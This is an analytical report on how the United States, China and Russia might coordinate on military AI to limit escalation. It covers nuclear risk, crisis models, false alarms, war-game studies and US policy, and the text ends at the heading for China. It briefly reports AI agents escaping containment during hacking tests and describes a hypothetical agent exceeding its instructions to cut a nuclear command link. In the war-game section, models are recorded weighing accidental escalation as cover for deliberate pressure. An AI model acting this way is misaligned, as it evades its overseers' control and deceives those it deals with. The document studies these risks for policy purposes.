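# Coordination between the United States, China and Russia on military AI to reduce the risk of escalation

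## Military AI, escalation and arms control: the background

Military AI integration means building artificial intelligence into a military's sensors, analysis, planning, command systems and weapons. The United States, China and Russia, which hold the three largest nuclear arsenals, are all pursuing it. A faulty system could mislead a commander, and even a system that works correctly could do something that a rival mistakes for an attack. None of the three will give up the technology, so the practical question is what they could usefully agree on about its military use.

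Qi (2026) of Peking University describes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* how the United States and China each see the other's new deployments as pressure, then spend as much or more to catch up. Qi expects neither government to make concessions on its own initiative. Russia is fighting in Ukraine, one of the wars in which AI already helps to plan and target strikes.

That leaves agreements about conduct and information. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for this approach. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) proposed measures to prevent accidents without restricting military innovation. The paper expected critics to object that diplomacy encourages accommodation to Beijing and that any deal would bind the United States more than China. It conceded that Beijing's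 poor record on earlier promises, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, called for vigilance. But it argued that Washington already has a settled policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. This argument addresses the concern about American freedom of action better than the concern about Chinese compliance.

### Where AI enters military work

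Intelligence analysts use AI to sift and summarise more images, intercepts and documents than they could read themselves, but it can also make things up. According to War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal of security affairs, a false report produced by AI brought the United States and China close to war in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran. The journal mentions this only in passing, which is weak support for so large a claim, but language models are known to make this type of error.

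Planning software proposes courses of action, and targeting software identifies and ranks targets. Militaries have used AI for both in Ukraine and the Middle East. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) noted that American forces also built it into their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, and described China's ambitions as clear but untested. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute dates wider diplomatic interest in such uses to 2023. Before then, governments had mainly discussed autonomous weapons.

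AI can help a drone navigate, recognise a target or keep flying after it loses contact with its operator. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's long-range bombers. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimates that the raids left about 60 of a fleet of roughly 67 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Russia spread many of the aircraft among other bases. The raids show that drones can reach nuclear forces, whatever part AI played in guiding them.

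For cyber operations, the clearest recent example comes from companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during tests of their hacking skills, according to a summary of a CNAS report by Ben Hayum. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without further instruction. No military had ordered these agents to act, but a military that used similar agents would be held responsible for the systems they entered.

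Early warning is the most sensitive use of military AI and the one outsiders know least about. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missile. The US Defense Department believes that China's satellites can spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. AI could help to sort real launches from false ones in that time. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, but because of secrecy they can only assume that it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routine monitoring of forces. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers the spread of AI into nuclear command systems the most serious long-term risk in the field.

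### Escalation and nuclear stability

Escalation is an increase in the scope or violence of a conflict. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act has an effect that the side responsible did not foresee. For example, one side might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft, unaware that the radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles, and the other side might conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Escalation is accidental when nobody ordered the act that caused it, for example when a software fault causes an unmanned ship to ram a foreign vessel.

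Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Counterforce means attacks, or the ability to attack, the other side's nuclear forces (its silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers). The better one side's counterforce, the less the other can count on its second strike. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. Qi sees AI putting pressure on this stability by improving counterforce. If better reconnaissance lets the stronger side find the weaker side's missiles, the weaker side may feel that it must launch them before they are destroyed.

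Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Because the launch order is a small part of NC3, a government can promise that a human will always decide on nuclear use and still let AI influence what that human sees.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that searches an area and dives on whatever matches its target profile. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to a human who formally decides. An example is a program that gives an officer a ranked list of buildings to bomb. The officer may have an hour to check the list, but the formal decision adds little if the officer has only ten seconds and cannot see why the program ranked the buildings as it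 did.

"Human control" can mean that a weapon cannot attack until a person approves (a human "in the loop") or that it attacks unless a person steps in (a human "on the loop"). The difference matters if jamming cuts the link between operator and weapon, because a weapon that needs approval will not attack, while one subject only to a veto can go ahead. A veto is also useless if the weapon acts before anyone can use it. Governments agree that human control matters, but they have not agreed how much understanding, time and power to refuse it requires. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that fits either arrangement.

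### Kinds of agreement

Arms control in the strict sense means agreed limits on which weapons states may build or deploy and what they may do with them, usually with ways to check compliance. Governments also have several weaker instruments, which can usefully be ranked by how much a state must commit to under each.

The least demanding kind of commitment is a unilateral statement, in which a government announces its own policy and accepts some embarrassment if it later breaks it. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first and repeated the promise in November 2025. Governments can drop such statements with little consequence. As Kristensen and Korda point out, the United States pledged in 1992 not to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy but is now developing one.

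Rival powers have been able to agree on joint declarations about nuclear weapons. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use them. Xi, Putin and Trump issued a declaration when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The 2022 statement did not restrain that war or the nuclear threats around it. A declaration can still give officials a reason to meet and work out what it requires, as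 CNAS wanted them to do with the 2024 statement.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes a state's conduct easier for its rivals to interpret without limiting its forces. It asks the state to disclose information or to keep a communication channel open and staffed. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the United States used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is another such measure. Its American name refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. States can easily abandon these measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement, the Vienna Document, called for. War on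 the Rocks argues that even a withdrawal has some value, because a rival's break from an agreed routine may give early warning that something is wrong.

Technical standards affect a military's internal work more deeply. Testing and evaluation are the procedures for establishing that an AI system works as intended and fails safely. Under a shared standard, engineers in rival countries would have to meet the same requirements, for instance that an unmanned boat must stop when it loses contact. Each side would benefit even if the other cheated, since its own boats would be safer. Comparing test results is harder, because they also show an enemy where a system fails. Qi raises "limited and localized" sharing of testing practices only as a future possibility. The idea is easier to explore in Track II dialogue, which consists of talks between unofficial experts, often former officials, that feed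 ideas to governments.

A verified treaty is the most demanding form of coordination, because a state accepts a legal limit and lets its rival gather evidence that it is complying. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, is an example. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and to have no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those out of service, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Each side could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The two governments also exchanged data and had a standing commission for talks.

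Verification, the collection of evidence by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement, worked for missiles and bombers because inspectors could count them. AI lacks distinguishability, meaning that an observer cannot easily tell a restricted military item or use from a permitted one, because the same software and computers can schedule truck repairs or choose targets. According to War on the Rocks, states also hesitate to accept any limit on AI because they do not yet know what military advantage it will bring.

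Agreements with more demanding terms do not reliably provide more safety. The pandemic halted New START's inspections in 2020, the invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, and the United States and Russia relied largely on their own intelligence for the treaty's last years. In a crisis, a hotline that somebody answers may help more than a treaty without working inspections.

### The nuclear setting in 2026

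New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*, 2026). Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. Trump called that a good idea but never formally answered, and said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Moscow would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026).

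The loss of information may matter as much as the loss of the caps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warned that without the data exchanges and the commission, each side would plan for the worst. The United States also has fewer people to negotiate a replacement. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists funding cuts at the State Department, the nuclear security agency's non-proliferation office and the office that oversees US intelligence.

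Kristensen and Korda put the three arsenals in January 2026 at these approximate numbers of warheads:

| | Deployed | Military stockpile (deployed and stored) | Retired, awaiting dismantling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | up to 34 | 620 | – | 620 |

China's deployed figure is very uncertain. It rests partly on what American officials have said in private about Chinese submarine patrols.

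China had about 600 warheads a year earlier, and no other country is expanding its arsenal faster. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) calculates that if China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still have only about a quarter of either country's current stockpile.

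Washington focuses on the growth of China's nuclear arsenal, while Beijing stresses how much smaller it is than those of the United States and Russia. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that "China will not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should cut first. In the autumn, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called Chinese participation neither fair nor reasonable, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that China says it will stop building if the United States gives up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do.

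The summit softened this position but did not clearly change it. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would join arms control. But the joint declaration contained no steps towards limits and set no date for the promised dialogue. Washington had already broken off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and China had let nuclear arms talks with the United States lapse after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that, the day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no basis yet for official disarmament talks, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries.

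## How military AI could start or worsen a crisis

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, one of the dialogue's American members, proposes a four-phase model of how a crisis involving military AI would unfold. In the initiation phase, an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a dangerous or provocative way. In the action phase, the system does something that another state can observe, such as breaking into a network or firing on a ship. The effect phase is the resulting harm to people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment. In the response phase, the harmed state tries to limit the damage, fights the force it holds responsible, or retaliates. If it uses AI to respond, that system may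 also fail or provoke another state, which would start the sequence again.

The technical failures in the model include errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot trace because nobody can explain how the AI reached its output, and natural interference with a signal. A crisis can also start when AI works properly, if a government deliberately uses it to disrupt or destroy another state's systems, or if an operator does so by accident or without permission.

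Sisson offers the model as a way to structure talks, not as a forecast. She notes that no accepted method exists for estimating how likely any such crisis is. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, agrees, saying there are too few data on real failures of military AI. He adds that a machine failure on its own rarely causes a crisis, and that crises more often arise when several parties act and misread each other's intentions.

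### The false report about a Chinese ship

An AI error and a human misjudgement reportedly combined to bring the United States and China close to war in spring 2026. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

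Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays CNN's account of an incident in which an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The military planned to put armed personnel on board the ship, and its aircraft were already in the air.

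Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with AI, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

Every account of the incident relies on CNN's unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii command where the manifest intelligence originated answered requests for comment. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. The sources describe a boarding that did not take place, and China might have responded to one with a protest. But an armed American boarding of a Chinese ship in wartime, on a false nuclear charge, could also have led to shooting.

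The incident only partly fits Sisson's model, because in her action phase an AI-enabled platform acts, whereas here people would have carried out the boarding. China would have seen a deliberate American operation and had no reason to suspect a software error. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not have applied.

The error also spread because it appeared in the standard report format, which officers trust, and nothing in the report showed how the analyst had reached the conclusion. Hindustan Times, citing intelligence experts quoted by CNN, reports that parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no common way to check the output. One source told CNN that there had been other such errors in the intelligence community.

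People can also blame AI for mistakes it did not make. After an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, critics suspected an AI targeting error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead. That account relies on unnamed sources. If Americans could not tell at first what had caused an American strike, a foreign government would have even more difficulty.

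### False warnings of attack

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because attacks are rare. To take invented figures, suppose a system detects 99.9% of nuclear attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, about 99% of the system's alarms will be false. A commander therefore learns little about whether an alarm is real from the system's accuracy alone.

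Over a million days, about 2,700 years, one would expect 10 attacks, and the system would detect practically all of them. On the other 999,990 days it would give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 10 of 1,010 alarms would be real. The exact calculation divides the chance of a correct alarm by the chance of any alarm:

(0.999 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

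The result depends much more on some of the assumptions than on others:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms occur on 0.01% of days instead of 0.1% | 9% |
| The daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A second, independent system of equal quality also gives an alarm | 91% |

Improving the missile warning system's ability to detect attacks would barely help, because it already misses almost none. AI would help more if it reduced false alarms, for instance by recognising harmless rocket launches. A second sensor helps most, because if it detects no attack, the chance that the first sensor's alarm is real falls back to 1 in 100,000.

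Using radar to confirm a satellite warning helps only if the two systems make separate mistakes. If the same AI model interprets both the satellite images and the radar tracks, one flaw in the model could produce both alarms, and a military could mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first.

The daily chance of an attack rises in a crisis, which makes an alarm more likely to be true. If that chance reaches 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same machine is as likely to be true as false. A leader's estimate of the chance can also rise when the real danger has not changed, for example if the leader reads a false intelligence report. An AI error in one office could therefore make a false alarm in another more convincing.

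The detection rate is also the hardest figure for a military to check. It can count false alarms in peacetime, but no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack that would show whether the system detects one. Engineers have to rely on simulations and test launches, and an enemy might attack in a way that neither includes.

A 1% chance of nuclear attack is too high to ignore, so a government might reasonably move its leaders to safety or disperse its bombers while it checks whether one is coming. Its rival can see some of these precautions and may take them for preparations to strike, which would restart Sisson's sequence without anyone firing a weapon. The pressure to act early is greater for a state that fears AI could help its enemy find its hidden nuclear forces.

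### Accidents that look like attacks

Other states can see what a military system does but not why, so they have difficulty telling an accident from an attack when deciding how to respond.

Cyber operations are the clearest example. Suppose one country sends an AI agent to collect information from a network that supports another country's armed forces. The agent finds a route into the nuclear command system and, while covering its tracks, shuts down a server, which cuts a communications link. The country under attack discovers the intrusion and the lost link, and has to consider whether its rival is preparing a nuclear strike.

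The agent may have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions, or been taken over by a third party. Sisson raises all three possibilities in later proposals, which The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported in September 2026. The country under attack might struggle to distinguish any of them from an order by its rival's government, and it might have only minutes to decide. The accused government may not know what happened either. Even if it knows the attack was an accident and says so, a guilty government would make the same claim.

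Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, which makes misreading more likely. In his comment on Sisson's model, Sun mentions missiles and bombers that can carry either type of weapon, and satellites with channels that serve both forces. An AI system that disabled such a satellite could cause inadvertent escalation even if it did exactly what its commander wanted.

Autonomous systems may also respond to each other before people understand what is happening. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals appeared with Sisson's, describes how this could happen in cyberspace, according to The Straits Times. One country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity and responds automatically. The other country mistakes this response for an attack and retaliates. The first country's system now faces real hostile activity. By the time officials meet, each side has evidence that the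 other attacked, even though the event that started the exchange may have been harmless.

Drones could escalate a crisis in a similar way if each side programmed them to treat certain manoeuvres as hostile. A collision at sea or in the air could then trigger the escalation, just as the first suspicious signal could.

The speed of military AI is dangerous only where governments have let machines act without human approval. Two defensive programs can clash on a network within seconds, but they cannot order a missile strike unless someone has given them that power. Leaders may still have hours to decide how to respond. The harder problem is that the clash may have damaged the networks leaders need to find out what happened and to talk to each other.

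### What language models do in simulated crises

Governments may also ask AI what to do next. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, argued that this could improve decisions, because AI could suggest options that a group under pressure had overlooked and make the group less likely to fix on its first idea or the latest news. Considering more options would take time, though the delay might be worth it. Carnegie also warned that AI could instead encourage groupthink.

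Researchers have used war games to test how language models behave in a crisis. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams of players. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected what they chose. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not meaningfully change the models' choices. A model that cannot represent such people well is a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader will react.

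In a more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

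In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The models saw descriptions of these options but not the numbers that Payne used to rank them.

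At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The share of each model's games in which it went at least this far was:

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
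| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

As for the last column, Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but each time it had chosen a lesser action and a random accident built into the game raised that action to all-out war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices, but his main text corrects this.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The most accommodating move the models made was a return to the starting position, which they chose in 6.9% of cases. After the 268 nuclear threats and attacks for which Payne could observe the opponent's next move, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

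Survey research by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited by Payne, suggests that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. If so, a government might see an advantage in such automation even though it makes an accident harder to stop.

#### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it usually showed restraint, used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

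In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, which led its opponent, Gemini, to predict that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the next turn, with defeat close, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The game's accident rule then escalated the campaign to all-out war.

Payne acknowledges that he did not test deadlines separately. The scenarios with a time limit also differed from the others in their stories, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a military that tested an AI adviser only in open-ended exercises could misjudge how cautious it is.

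The accident rule also provides some evidence about misattribution. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model chose. Only the side responsible was told that the change was accidental. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

Models sometimes considered exploiting their own accidents. Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation could serve as cover for deliberate nuclear pressure, because its opponent would assume that both were part of one plan. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also considered taking advantage of an accident that had made them look reckless. A human government might be tempted to do the same, so its rival has reason to doubt any later claim that an action was accidental.

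#### How much the games reveal about governments

The main objection to such experiments is that they lack real stakes and a real chain of command. The model is in no danger from a war it starts. In a real crisis, a government would also ask generals, diplomats and intelligence officers for advice, and a president could ignore the AI.

Payne accepts that his scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He considers the research useful because he expects military AI to move beyond analysis and decision support into target selection, assessments of escalation and crisis communication. He adds that researchers can run thousands of simulated crises with models, which they cannot do with real leaders, provided that they first establish where the models do and do not resemble people.

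A related criticism is that the Cold War setting led the models to copy a familiar story. Payne replies that some historical context is useful, that each model played both countries, and that the same setting produced very different behaviour. If the setting had determined the result, he argues, the models would have behaved more alike and managed the crisis as carefully as Cold War leaders did.

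The differences between the models answer the criticism about history better than they answer doubts about the rules. In Payne's game, both sides lose forces in the fighting, but the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory wins. This rule pushes all the models towards escalation, even if they behave differently from one another. It also makes it less surprising that the models made no concessions.

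The study also covers only 21 games, which Payne says is enough to identify major patterns but not to establish statistical confidence in every finding. He also expected newer versions to replace the models soon. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use. The most practically useful finding is that models given the same facts behaved very differently, and that one of them changed its behaviour under time pressure.

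War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. Neither the United States nor China can therefore assume that only its rival's models have this problem, though a recommendation can do harm only if a person acts on it.

### How people respond to AI advice

People may follow a machine even when they have good reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Either can make a crisis worse, because an officer might believe a false alarm or dismiss a real one.

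Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to advice from AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected how much they relied on AI.

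The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how trained officers would behave in a war. Still, it suggests that basic training in AI could make some people trust it more than they should. To prevent this, a military would need to teach its staff how its systems fail as well as how to operate them.

Later studies found similar problems with language models. Defense One (2026), an American news site, described research from the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time checking a model's answers. They relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Researchers at Princeton found that chatbots that tend to agree with users can give them false confidence and reinforce their views. Such a chatbot might agree with an officer who already suspects an attack, when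 a sceptical colleague would have asked for evidence.

The reporting on the Chinese ship suggests that intelligence staff face the same problem. According to Știrile ProTV, several of CNN's sources said that young analysts in particular are used to AI tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. Some older officials, including supporters of military AI, thought that it had pressured analysts to produce and distribute intelligence faster.

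Frequent false alarms can instead lead people to distrust a system. In the worked example, 99 out of 100 alarms are false, so an operator would soon learn to expect another mistake. That expectation is sensible in peacetime, but in a crisis, when an attack is more likely, it could delay a necessary response. An operator therefore needs to know how far to trust the system under the current conditions, and a single accuracy figure does not provide that.

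A human approval step does not solve the problem by itself. In his comment on Sisson's model, Sun considers it little more than a formality in many systems nominally under human control. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials had the time to reread the report and the authority to stop the operation. After a missile warning, officials could have only a few minutes, and all their information might already have passed through the same AI.

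## What the American, Chinese and Russian governments are building and which limits they accept

All three governments say people will remain responsible for military AI. Only the United States has published a detailed rule on what this requires of its forces, and it is rewriting that rule while trying to field autonomous systems much faster.

### The United States

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it calls for "appropriate" human judgment and requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. This review is in addition to the testing that every weapon undergoes, according to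 a Pentagon release carried by DoD ManTech. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including operator-supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the policy and called it an inadequate response to the legal and security risks. The directive applies only to weapons, so it does not cover software that just advises an officer, such as the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring much of this software under the directive.

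On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September and the Pentagon has apparently not published a revision, so foreign governments have only the 2023 text.

The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers". The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition even if the human overseeing it had only a veto.

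The memorandum cancels President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The published text of the new memorandum does not repeat the ban, although its classified annex may.

The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their AI. This clause is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out in its introduction that accountability now rests with the military chain of command, not outside regulators.

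#### The push to field AI faster

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* lists seven lead projects. One, Swarm Forge, is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against drone swarms. Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work that, according to Breaking Defense, ranges from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

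The US military's targeting doctrine changed in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on an expected shift from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the chapter is about the future and the official was describing current practice, but a Chinese planner would still have reason to prepare for the more autonomous systems.

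In 2026 the Pentagon supplied its forces in the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). It is unclear from these totals how many of the systems can choose their own targets. The Pentagon plans similar deliveries to its Indo-Pacific forces, which operate near Chinese forces.

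The Pentagon has asked Congress for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, up from about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects whether they followed the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the staff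 shortage affects the whole department.

#### Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead the command, which is meant to get drones and other robotic systems to all the armed services faster than the normal purchasing system can. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will test these systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat testing would provide better evidence of how the systems perform, but any failures would happen while facing an enemy.

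The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. (A smaller body of the same name, which U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced in April, belongs to the regional command for Latin America.)

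Vincent writes that Congress must authorise the new command, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it under existing law, although its special purchasing powers may need legislation and the Senate must confirm its commander. The start-up money was to come from a budget bill whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress for the command itself also looked weak by December.

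A single headquarters could make coordination easier by applying an agreed safety rule to every service's drones. But the memo's mission statement is about speed, scale and cost, and does not mention accidents or escalation.

Congress may also set its own limits. A Senate committee has approved rules for autonomous weapons, while the House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. Final passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

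#### What Washington wants from coordination

The Trump administration opposes international regulation that could slow American AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to centrally control AI.

Trump has been more open to a direct deal with Xi. After their meeting in November 2026, he said both wanted moderate safety rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, The Epoch Times). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and saw no conflict between this and winning the AI race. The US government therefore seems willing to accept limits on its use of AI as long as they don't slow development.

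### China

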